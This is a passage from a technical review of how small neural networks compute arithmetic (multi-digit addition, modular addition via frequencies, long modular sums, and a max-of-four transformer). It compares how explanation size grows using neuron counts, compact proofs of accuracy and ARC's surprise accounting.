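Keeping only the 48 uses identified in a five-digit model, out of 152 possible ones, preserved 94 per cent of its accuracy under mean ablation. Under resample ablation, a harsher test, it preserved 62 per cent, while a random set of the same size preserved none. Some parts missing from the identified set are backups, and removing them one at a time has little effect. Quirke and colleagues found more of this redundancy for longer numbers, so the counts for them may be too low.

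### One adder for 30 digits

Researchers can also build a reusable column rule by hand. Cho, Cha and colleagues constructed an adder with two attention heads in *Position Coupling* (2024), where one head adds matching digits without carrying. Such constructions show that a transformer can use one rule at many positions, but not that training will find that rule.

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write adders into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 language models, which use one token per digit. Each adder uses the same parts for numbers of every length from 1 to 30 digits. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, yet all ten adders it produced answered every test question correctly, with 100 questions at each length up to 30 digits.

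Ordinary training did much worse on longer numbers. Rivadeneira Quintero trained added weights in the larger model on 25,600 examples of up to 12 digits. Accuracy was 91.5 per cent within that range, 13 per cent from 13 to 20 digits, and zero from 21 to 30. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models did not learn addition in the human digit-by-digit order, even when they were larger or had already been trained on text. The order of learning is only indirect evidence about the algorithm a model ends up with, but it is another reason not to assume that training will produce the school method.

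The agent's adders have a limit similar to that of the one-layer transformers. They can fail when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9, with the exact number depending on the adder. A test with 100 random questions at every length from 1 to 30 would contain, on average, only about 0.3 questions with a run of five or more such columns. A rule that fails on longer carries can therefore still get all 3,000 additions right, so a test of whether one rule covers every length has to include those carries deliberately.

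## Modular addition networks: larger moduli and longer sums

Several of the networks that add ordinary numbers fail on long runs of carries. Modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a modulus p, has no carries. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task alone and understand in unusual detail how they work. Researchers can widen the domain by raising the modulus, which gives N = p² pairs of numbers to add, or by keeping the modulus fixed and adding more than two numbers.

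### Adding angles at several frequencies

The networks add angles on circles, much as Llama-3.1-8B does. They place each number a at the angle 2πfa/p, where the frequency f is the whole number of turns the angle makes as a goes from 0 to p. Adding p to a number leaves its angle unchanged, so multiples of p drop out automatically.

For each possible answer c, a frequency f contributes a score of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency is enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer then scores almost as well. With p = 59, the gap is only 0.0057. As in Llama, a second frequency helps separate close answers. Adding the scores for frequencies 1 and 8 raises the smallest gap to 0.32.

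McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the neurons that produce these scores. In their model, a neuron with frequency f has the activation

ReLU[ cos(2πf(a − s)/p) + cos(2πf(b − t)/p) ]

Here s and t are the values of a and b that activate the neuron most strongly, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron adds a multiple of cos(2πf(c − s − t)/p) to the score of each answer c, so it gives the largest increases to answers near s + t on its circle. Neurons with the same frequency but different values of s and t form a cluster, and their contributions add up to roughly cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p).

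To test this model, the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves. MLPs with one to four hidden layers kept 100 per cent accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed terms that depend on a + b.

Earlier researchers had divided such networks into two types. "Clock" networks add the angles of the two numbers, while "pizza" networks average the two points on the circle. McCracken and colleagues argue that both follow a single template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

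A neuron can compute with remainders in a similar way. With p = 66 and f = 11, it responds identically to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. With p = 67, a prime, no such exact groups exist, but the neuron still responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle. The network combines several of these rough groupings so that one answer fits them clearly better than the rest.

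### How many frequencies a larger modulus needs

McCracken and colleagues trained a separate network for each modulus p. For MLPs, they used 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, so the domain grew from 9 input pairs to about 25 million. For transformers, the largest modulus was 4,013. The number of distinct frequencies closely fitted a logarithmic function of p for both types of network.

This slow growth appears when the network has more than one hidden layer or a trainable embedding, a table that gives each number its own adjustable list of values. An MLP with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, where each number has its own on-off input, instead learns all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies (29 for p = 59 and 33 for p = 66). Since N = p², the number of frequencies grows with an exponent of 1/2, the same as for a scheme with one entry per operand value. All these frequencies follow the same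 rule, so an exponent of 1/2 can arise without stored answers. The researchers do not know why an embedding or an extra layer slows the growth.

They do offer a theorem on how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses K frequencies chosen at random, all contributing equally, so the right answer scores K. The right answer should beat every wrong one by more than δK, where δ is the required margin as a share of the top score. If ε is the acceptable chance of failure, the theorem requires

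K > 2 ln(p/2ε) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a success probability of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, both ε and δ are 0.1, and the denominator is 2.45. With p = 59, the numerator is 11.4 and the result is 4.6, so the network needs 5 frequencies. With p = 59,000, the numerator is 25.2 and the result is 10.3, so it needs 11. The number of frequencies about doubles while the number of input pairs grows a millionfold, which gives a local exponent of 0.06.

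The logarithm comes from the number of wrong answers the network has to rule out. An answer that is wrong by d scores almost as well as the right one only if fd/p is close to a whole number for every frequency f. At a margin of 0.1, each additional random frequency multiplies the chance of this by about 0.29. There are roughly p/2 different errors, because errors of d and −d produce the same score. With K frequencies, the expected number of errors that score almost as well as the right answer is therefore about 0.29ᴷ × p/2, which should be below 0.1. Doubling p doubles the number of possible errors, and K has to increase by only about 0.57 to compensate.

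McCracken and colleagues call this derivation a heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only for small angles, and it assumes that training picks frequencies at random. Well-chosen frequencies can do better. At p = 59, frequencies 1 and 8 alone give a gap of 0.32 out of a top score of 2, a margin of 0.16. But the number of frequencies, K, must still grow at least logarithmically with p if the gap is to stay a fixed share of the top score. The K angles place the p answers in a K-dimensional space, and the number of well-separated points that fit there grows at most exponentially with K.

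The theorem's growth rate has better support than its exact counts. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the formula reduces to K > ln p, which is about 4.5 for moduli 89 and 91, close to the number of clusters in trained networks. However, the researchers chose these values as an example and say it is unclear which values describe real networks. The measured growth rate is also uncertain, because ln p and p^0.17 both roughly double between p = 59 and p = 4,999. Both grow far more slowly than p/2.

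The training settings also varied with the modulus. For the MLPs, weight decay was 2,000 times weaker at p = 4,999 than at p = 59, and the learning rate was 80 times lower. The curve therefore reflects these settings as well as the size of the task.

### Frequencies, neurons and weights

Each MLP in this experiment had eight times as many neurons as its modulus, or 472 neurons for p = 59 and 39,992 for p = 4,999. If training keeps a constant share of these neurons in use, the number in use has an exponent of 1/2 because of how the network widths were chosen, even though the number of frequencies grows logarithmically. McCracken and colleagues prove only the obvious lower bound, that each frequency needs at least a constant number of neurons, and leave open how many it needs.

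Their construction based on the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem uses one frequency for each factor of the modulus and one neuron for each possible remainder modulo that factor. This takes O(log p) frequencies and O(p) neurons, so the two counts can be far apart. For p = 91 = 7 × 13, it uses 2 frequencies and 7 + 13 = 20 neurons. For p = 118 = 2 × 59, it uses 2 frequencies and 61 neurons, and for p = 9,998 = 2 × 4,999, it uses 2 frequencies and 5,001 neurons. Between the last two moduli, the local exponent is 0 for frequencies and 0.99 for neurons. A modulus with many small factors needs far fewer neurons. For example, 30,030, the product of the primes from 2 to 13, needs only 6 frequencies and 41 neurons.

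A different way to estimate the number of neurons is to ask how many random ones would do the job. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, prove that a wide enough network of random ReLU neurons almost certainly gives the right answer for any chosen pair when p is an odd prime. Each neuron has the form described above, with a prescribed frequency and independent random phases that determine where it responds most strongly. Averaging one neuron's contribution to answer c over all phases gives an integral, which equals

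(4/3π²) cos(2πf(c − a − b)/p)

The integral equals the angle-addition score times a constant. Each neuron is a random sample from the integral, and the average over many neurons approximates it. An explanation can therefore cover a whole cluster by giving the frequency, the formula and a limit on the error, without describing each neuron separately. If the network uses random phases, one neuron's contribution may make little sense by itself even though the cluster's total is easy to predict.

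The proof also limits the error. For a network with D neurons, the chance of a wrong answer to a given pair is at most

2p exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/3π²)(1 − cos(2π/p))

For large p, Δ is approximately 8/(3p²), so keeping the chance of failure below ε takes about 10p⁴ ln(2p/ε) neurons. At p = 113 and ε = 0.1, that is nearly 13 billion, although Wang and colleagues trained networks with only 2,000 neurons that almost always answered correctly. As a measure of explanation size, this bound would have an exponent slightly above 2, about twice that of a lookup table.

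The bound is so large because it allows for the worst choice of frequencies. If every neuron has the same frequency, the closest wrong answer scores only slightly lower than the right one, so even a small random error can change the result. If the neurons are instead evenly divided among frequencies with a margin of 0.1, as in the theorem on frequencies, the same argument uses a constant Δ of about 0.0135, and the required width grows in proportion to ln p.

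The table compares these counts at two moduli. The larger one stands for a prime near 59,000, which is beyond the range of moduli on which McCracken and colleagues trained networks. The bounds allow a 10 per cent chance of failure on a given pair.

| Quantity | p = 59 | p near 59,000 | Local exponent in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, one hidden layer and one-hot inputs | 29 | 29,500 | 0.50 |
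| Frequencies, chosen at random with margin 0.1 | 5 | 11 | 0.06 |
| Neurons, at eight times the modulus | 472 | 472,000 | 0.50 |
| Random neurons, worst choice of frequencies | 870 million | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 2.05 |
| Random neurons, frequencies with margin 0.1 | 2.8 million | 5.5 million | 0.05 |

The last two rows are upper limits on what random neurons need, so neither number is a realistic estimate of an explanation's size. But they show that a small change in a proof's assumptions can reduce an exponent from 2 to almost 0. A researcher who can prove only a loose bound might wrongly conclude that the network has no compact explanation.

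Counting weights gives another exponent. Each neuron in Wang and colleagues' networks has 3p weights: one for every value of a, one for every value of b and one for every answer. The exponent for weights would be 1/2 even if the number of neurons stayed constant. But the cosine formula generates all 3p weights from the neuron's frequency and phases, so a description that uses the formula does not have to list them.

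### One algorithm with different numbers of neurons

The number of neurons can also change while the modulus and the algorithm stay the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. They varied only the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights.

To count the neurons in use, they measured the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

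effective neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all 256 neurons have equally strong outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has any. Networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, had about 154 effective neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers rescaled the error signals to the same size for every neuron, the count rose to 254. Both kinds of network used the angle-addition method, and a fitted trigonometric formula gave the right answer to every held-out pair for both. Average test accuracy was 99.8 per cent with Adam and 97.6 per cent after the rescaling.

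The difference comes from weight decay. A neuron remains useful only if its error signal is strong enough to stop its weights from shrinking. Under Adam, some neurons receive signals too weak to do this and fall out of use. Making the signals equal keeps all the neurons in use. The researchers confirmed this by adjusting each neuron's weight decay instead of its error signal, which had nearly the same effect. When they switched a network that had already learned addition with Adam to equal signals, the computation spread over nearly all its neurons while test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

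Pruning does not remove the problem. Sager and colleagues pruned networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, removing the neurons with the weakest outgoing weights first and stopping before the network became too inaccurate. This left an average of 143 neurons under Adam and 1,692 under equal signals. A more careful method, which tests how removals affect accuracy, left 33 to 98 neurons under Adam and 138 to 229 under equal signals.

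All these circuits add the same 961 pairs of numbers. If a researcher used Adam on one domain and equal signals on a domain a hundred times larger, the increase from 143 to 1,692 neurons would produce a local exponent of 0.54 even if the larger domain needed no extra neurons. Every point on a growth curve therefore has to use the same learning rule. Even that may not be enough, because the balance between error signals and weight decay also depends on the settings, which McCracken and colleagues changed from one modulus to the next.

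When Sager and colleagues made the layers eight times as wide, the effective count also rose, from 154 to 332 under Adam and from 254 to 2,046 under equal signals. The second increase is almost exactly proportional to the width.

### Adding more numbers at once

The other way to widen the domain is to keep p fixed and add m numbers instead of two. A network that read the numbers one at a time could reuse a two-number adder, but a network with a single hidden layer has to process them all in one step. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove how many neurons two kinds of network need to do this. The input records only how often each number from 0 to p − 1 occurs.

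In a ReLU network, the number of neurons has to grow with the length of the sum. Huang and Li's theorem covers neurons without a bias, a constant that some networks add to each neuron's input. It requires a width of at least

(m − p)/(p + 2)

For p = 10, a sum of 130 terms needs at least 120/12 = 10 neurons, and a sum of 1,210 terms needs at least 1,200/12 = 100.

Their proof counts breakpoints, the places where a neuron switches on or off. A simple version starts with m zeros and changes them to ones, one at a time. The total rises from 0 to m, so the right answer cycles through 0, 1, 2, ..., p − 1. Each ReLU neuron has at most one breakpoint along this straight path through the inputs. Between breakpoints, every answer's score changes at a constant rate.

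On such a stretch, an answer that scores highest at two totals also scores highest at every total between them, because a straight line that is above another at two points is above it everywhere between them. Each stretch can therefore include at most p consecutive totals, since the next total would have the same correct answer as the first. With d neurons there are at most d + 1 stretches, which must cover m + 1 totals, so d must be at least (m + 1)/p − 1. This is slightly stronger than the published bound and gives 13 neurons for 130 terms and 121 for 1,210. It also holds for neurons with a bias, since a bias only moves the breakpoint.

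Linear growth in width is also enough. Two ReLU neurons can make a step that rises from 0 to 1 just as the total reaches a multiple of p. The network uses one such step per multiple to subtract p from the total, which leaves the remainder. The total is at most m(p − 1), so there are fewer than m steps, and the network needs at most 2m neurons. The smallest possible width for 1,210 terms modulo 10 is therefore between 121 and 2,420.

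The growth exponent depends on what counts as an input. If each ordered sequence of m numbers is an input, then N = pᵐ, so log N is proportional to m and a width linear in m is logarithmic in N. For p = 10, the domain grows from 10¹³⁰ to 10¹²¹⁰ sequences while the published minimum width grows from 10 to 100 neurons, which gives a local exponent below 0.001.

But this network never receives the order of the numbers, so all sequences with the same counts are one input. There are about 4.1 × 10¹³ distinct inputs for 130 terms and 1.6 × 10²² for 1,210, which gives a local exponent of 0.12. For fixed p and very long sums, the number of distinct inputs grows like m to the power p − 1, so the exponent approaches 1/(p − 1) and the explanation grows as a small power of N rather than logarithmically. The exponents from counting ordered and unordered inputs are both far below a lookup table's, but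 only the unordered count leaves out the reorderings that the input format already removes.

A neuron count also does not show how regular the solution can be. In the staircase construction, every step follows the same rule at a different multiple of p, so a short instruction can describe them all. But a single layer cannot run a loop, so its neurons have to spell out each step, much like the written-out digit table.

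### Two neurons for a sum of any length

Replacing ReLU with a sine function removes this growth. Let T be the total of the m numbers. One sine neuron can compute sin(2πT/p), and another can use a bias of a quarter turn to compute cos(2πT/p). The score for answer c is then

cos(2πc/p) cos(2πT/p) + sin(2πc/p) sin(2πT/p) = cos(2π(T − c)/p)

This is highest when c is the remainder of T, so two neurons give the right answer for every m. Without a bias, two neurons are still enough for any single length, because the network can divide the quarter turn equally among the m terms. Huang and Li's bias-free construction for all lengths uses about p/2 neurons and answers at least a fraction 1 − 1/p of the inputs correctly when p is odd.

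The two-neuron network has a growth exponent of 0, but its size is not directly comparable to that of a ReLU network, because a single sine neuron supplies the repeating pattern that a ReLU network has to assemble from many steps. The network also uses only one frequency, which makes its margin small. For p = 97, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998.

A network with few sine neurons can still memorise its answers. Huang and Li cite a classical result that, with the right value of a, the sign of sin(ax) can fit any yes-or-no labels on certain arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers. The weight a is then very precise, and its digits store the answers. The two-neuron adder's weights are instead multiples of 2π/p, all given by a short formula. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to count the bits in the weights as well as the neurons.

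### Why a ReLU network without bias cannot fit two lengths

Huang and Li also prove that a one-layer ReLU network without biases can't correctly compute every sum at two different lengths unless the lengths leave the same remainder when divided by p. This is because multiplying all the network's inputs by a positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, so its top answer depends only on the proportions of the inputs.

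Suppose that p = 10 and the input consists of 12 ones, so the right answer is 2. For 13 ones the right answer is 3, but this input is the earlier one multiplied by 13/12, so the network has to give the same answer to both. Adding neurons cannot fix this. Lengths of 12 and 22 do not conflict in this example, because both sums end in 2.

A fixed network of this kind therefore has no growth curve over sums of different lengths, because it makes mistakes once the domain contains two incompatible lengths. Adding biases removes this obstacle because the scores no longer scale with the input. The staircase construction then works for all lengths up to a chosen maximum, with a number of neurons proportional to that maximum. However, no ReLU network with a fixed number of neurons can handle every length, as the breakpoint count shows.

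Huang and Li trained networks with 1,024 neurons on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 terms, using moduli 53 and 97, then tested them on sums of up to 811 terms. With enough training examples, sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and nearly perfect on much longer sums. Adding a bias made this more reliable. ReLU networks without biases did poorly even on the training lengths, and their accuracy fell to chance on longer sums.

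The theorems explain only part of this failure. The seven training lengths all leave different remainders when divided by the modulus, so no ReLU network without biases could have been perfect on them. But the proof guarantees only a few conflicts between proportional inputs, too few to explain a fall to chance accuracy. Width is not the limit either, because the published bound requires only 8 neurons for 811 terms modulo 97, and the network had 1,024. Training evidently did not produce a method that extends to longer sums. Testing ReLU networks with biases would show how much of the failure comes from leaving them out.

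## Proof length for a transformer that picks the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves that particular trained networks answer at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. For these proofs, the explanation size S is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute that minimum share. Huang and Li proved how many neurons a network needs to add long lists of numbers, but their theorems can't certify that a particular trained network adds correctly.

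Running a network on every input establishes its accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof has to rely on a description of how the network works. If the description fits the network poorly, the proof guarantees little about the network's accuracy.

The task is to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, differing only in random seed, on random sequences equal in number to about 2 per cent of the possible inputs. On average, the transformers get 99.92 per cent of all inputs right.

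### Attending to the largest number and copying it

Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives every number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number 1 smaller, so in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7 nearly all the weight goes to 50. The head then copies what it attends to, because each number raises its own score as an answer more than it raises any other number's. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

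The order of the numbers also has little influence on the answer, as does a direct path from the last number to the answer that bypasses the head. When Gross and colleagues switched off the effect of order on attention, average accuracy only changed from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

### Brute force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations, and the accuracy it guarantees equals the true accuracy.

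The cubic proof relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of different smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the proof keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other positions so that at most one other value appears, as in 12, 50, 12, 7 or 31, 50, 31, 7. If the network is right on all these simplified sequences, it must be right on the original.

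A simplified sequence depends on only three values and the number of copies, which leaves roughly 260,000 cases if the proof always assumes the worst order. The proof calculates each number's effects once and reuses them, so it needs only 2²⁵ operations, about 34 million. It certifies 95.3 per cent of inputs on average. It does not certify some sequences that the network gets right, because it certifies a sequence only if all its simplified versions pass in the worst order.

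The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three values. A number 4 below the largest gets only about 1/140 of the weight that the largest gets, so its exact value hardly matters. The proof chooses a gap, such as 4, and assumes the worst about all numbers at least that far below the largest. It counts a sequence as wrong if a smaller number falls inside that gap. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and this step counts about 6.9 per cent of sequences as wrong.

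The proof also loses accuracy when it handles two effects separately. Suppose one effect rises by 10 whenever another falls by 10. Their sum never changes, but a proof that takes the worst case of each could conclude that the sum might be 10 lower. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of one effect into the other and taking the worst case only of what is left. With this refinement, their best sub-cubic strategy certifies 70.2 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 34.9 per cent without it.

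In the table, v is the number of possible values and k is the sequence length, so N = vᵏ. The exponents are for growing v, with k = 4 and the network's width held constant.

| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Certified accuracy | Exponent in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 1.25 |
| Cubic | v³ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 0.75 |
| Sub-cubic, best average | v² | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 0.5 |
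| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | v² | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 0.5 |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the direct path | v² | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | 0.5 |

Brute force has a higher exponent than a lookup table because the computation per input also grows with v. Doubling v multiplies the number of four-number sequences by 16 and doubles the number of possible answers the network scores for each one.

The exponents would change if the network became wider as v grew. If width were proportional to v, the length of the sub-cubic proofs would also be on the order of v³, and their exponent would be 0.75, the same as the cubic proof's.

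Even a perfect proof would have an exponent of at least 1/4, because reading the weights takes time proportional to v, the number of possible values. Each value has its own 32 weights where it enters the network and another 32 where it leaves as an answer. The network therefore grows with the range of values, even though the rule "pick the largest" stays the same length.

These proofs treat the network's numbers as exact. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to future work.

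### Longer sequences

Longer sequences also widen the domain. The researchers trained another 604 networks, including sets for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers from the same range. They estimated how much computation brute force would take on these networks, without running it. For 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

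| Numbers in the sequence | Inputs (N) | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic certified accuracy | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2²⁴ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| 5 | 2³⁰ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 2²² | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 2²³ | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |

As the sequence grows from 4 to 20 numbers, the local exponent is 1.05 for brute force, 0.04 for the cubic proof and 0.03 for the sub-cubic one. The cubic proof grows slowly because its simplified sequences contain at most three different values, however long they are. The proof's length is proportional to k², and k is proportional to log N when v is constant, so the proof grows polylogarithmically with N.

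The cubic proof therefore has an exponent of 0.75 when the range of numbers widens and about 0.04 when the sequences lengthen, although the networks use much the same mechanism. An exponent for proof length should be reported with a description of how the domain grew.

### Slower growth for a weaker guarantee

In the four-number task, each step to a lower exponent also lowers the certified accuracy. The best sub-cubic strategy leaves about 5 million inputs without a guarantee, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The strategy with a crude bound on the direct path has the same exponent and needs almost the same amount of computation, but certifies only about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million. A proof that accuracy is at least 0 per cent needs no computation on any domain, so its exponent is 0. As with faithfulness, exponents are comparable only at equal certified accuracy.

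Most of the reduction in operations comes from the facts about attention and copying, rather than from the weaker guarantee. Checking only about 70 per cent of the inputs by brute force would still take nearly 50 million times as many operations as the sub-cubic proof, and the exponent for brute force would stay at 1.25. Checking 95.3 per cent, to match the cubic proof, would take about 4 million times as many operations as that proof.

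The exponents for longer sequences are too low for a similar reason. The cubic proof certifies 95.3 per cent accuracy for sequences of four numbers but only 88.4 per cent for sequences of 20, while the networks' true accuracy falls only to about 99.5 per cent. Restoring the original guarantee by checking more sequences individually would mean running the network on about 7 per cent of the domain, which would take roughly 2¹⁴⁴ operations and raise the local exponent from 0.04 to 1.24. A better proof might restore it with far fewer operations, but until someone finds one, the 0.04 exponent describes proofs whose guarantee weakens as sequences get longer.

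Gross and colleagues also tested whether a better description of a network leads to a better guarantee for the same effort. Some of their proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. This approximation fits some networks better than others, and the proofs generally certify higher accuracy for those networks. For the simplest such strategy, the closeness of the fit accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in certified accuracy. Across strategies the relationship reverses, because proofs that use more understanding also simplify the network more, which lowers the accuracy they can certify.

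### Unexplained dimensionality

Proof length measures understanding only indirectly, so Gross and colleagues also measure how much each proof leaves unexplained. They divide the network's computation into parts whose structure the proof uses and parts it treats as black boxes. The unexplained dimensionality is the number of free values needed to specify everything the black boxes do.

In the brute-force proof, the whole network is a black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores for each, so the unexplained dimensionality is 64⁵, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof needs only five tables: three with 64 × 64 entries, for the effects of the numbers on attention and on the answer, and two with 64 × 4 entries, for the effects of position. These tables hold 12,800 values in total, so the unexplained dimensionality is about 2¹⁴. For most of the sub-cubic proofs it is about 2¹³, and for some it is 2¹².

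The network has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the 12,800 values in the tables, because the tables are products of smaller sets of weights. Their values therefore cannot be arbitrary, but the cubic proof does not use this constraint.

As v grows with k fixed at 4, unexplained dimensionality grows with an exponent of 1.25 for brute force and 0.5 for the cubic proof, whose computation grows with an exponent of 0.75. When sequences lengthen from 4 to 20 numbers, the cubic proof's unexplained dimensionality stays close to 2¹⁴, even though its computation increases 16-fold.

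Proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter, a pattern the researchers call suggestive. But the number of unexplained dimensions doesn't reflect how much a proof certifies. The best sub-cubic strategy and the one that certifies 57 inputs both leave about 2¹³ dimensions unexplained.

### Small errors that compound

To shorten their proofs further, the researchers had to simplify the table of attention scores, which is the product of four smaller matrices of weights. They separated the strong, simple patterns in each matrix from a small remainder that looks like noise. The proof needs a limit on how much this remainder could change the attention given to one number compared with another.

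Moving from one number to the next changes the attention score by about 7 on the same scale. The table gives each limit in steps of that size for the network the researchers studied most closely.

| How the proof limits the remainder | Largest difference in score | Steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the true value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices, then apply a general bound | 10.7 | 1.6 |
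| Bound each matrix separately, then multiply the bounds | 43 | 6 |
| Use a cheaper bound for each matrix, then multiply | 2,732 | about 400 |

The noise in the matrices has too small an effect to make the model confuse neighbouring numbers. The bound that takes the least compute allows for an error of about 400 steps, which makes it useless because the whole range from 0 to 63 spans only 63 steps. Multiplying separate bounds assumes that the error in each matrix lines up with the error in the next in the most damaging way. Noise rarely does this, but a proof has to allow for it unless something rules it out.

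Gross and colleagues found a better method that limits the difference to 5.67, less than one step, but it still requires multiplying some of the matrices. A version that avoids these multiplications raises the limit to 97, or about 14 steps. The proof then can't rule out that a number well below the largest receives just as much attention, and a strategy that uses this version certifies only 29 per cent of inputs for the same network.

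The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more stages. A long proof, like the loose bounds for modular addition, would then be poor evidence that a network lacks a compact algorithm.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is proving that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the natural estimate if the digits show no pattern.

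ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. They give a best estimate, which researchers revise if they find more structure. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, drafted one for the largest-number networks. It follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are. However, an estimate can be too high if it misses structure that makes the network fail.

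Without a guarantee, there is no certified accuracy with which to judge an explanation. ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of free choices it contains. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour is once you know the explanation. If the explanation gives the behaviour a probability of p, this second surprise is log₂(1/p) bits.

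ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

One partial explanation is that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and leaves 106.25 bits of surprise. Adding the pattern of the NOT gates takes another 15 bits and reduces the surprise by almost exactly the same amount. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two halves is always true. It takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

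The last two columns below extend this example to a 16-input circuit of the same design. They come from ARC's formulas and simple arithmetic and are not in its article.

| Explanation | Total bits, 8 inputs (N = 256) | Total bits, 16 inputs (N = 65,536) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 65,536 | 1.00 |
| Final gate is OR | 107.25 | 27,201 | 1.00 |
| Final gate and NOT gates | 107.17 | 25,282 | 0.99 |
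| One half negates the other | 23 | 47 | 0.13 |

The OR-gate explanation takes 1 bit to state for a circuit of any size. If length were the only measure, its exponent would be 0, better than the full explanation's. Under surprise accounting, its exponent is 1 because the behaviour it leaves unexplained grows with the domain, so a short explanation that explains little no longer has an advantage.

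The method heavily penalises explanations that are almost right. If an explanation gives every correct answer a probability of 95 per cent, it leaves 0.074 bits per input. That is about 80 times less than the 6 bits needed to store an answer from 0 to 63, but the sum over all inputs still grows in proportion to N. The exponent for the total will therefore approach 1 on a large enough domain unless the explanation becomes more accurate as the domain widens. In such cases, the number of bits per input is more informative than the exponent.

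ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. In practice, though, someone has to find a better explanation before it can be compared with the table. ARC hopes to automate this search, but its article works through the calculation only for the circuit, not for a trained network.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on the related principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest complete description. They treat the search for an explanation as a constrained optimisation problem. They also measure faithfulness and complexity separately, which would make it easier to compare equally faithful explanations.

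### Other tasks and larger models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations that researchers have found by other methods. Most of the tests so far involve small networks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. For their proof, they build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly and is so symmetrical that one run is enough to check it. They then bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and certify every pair for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

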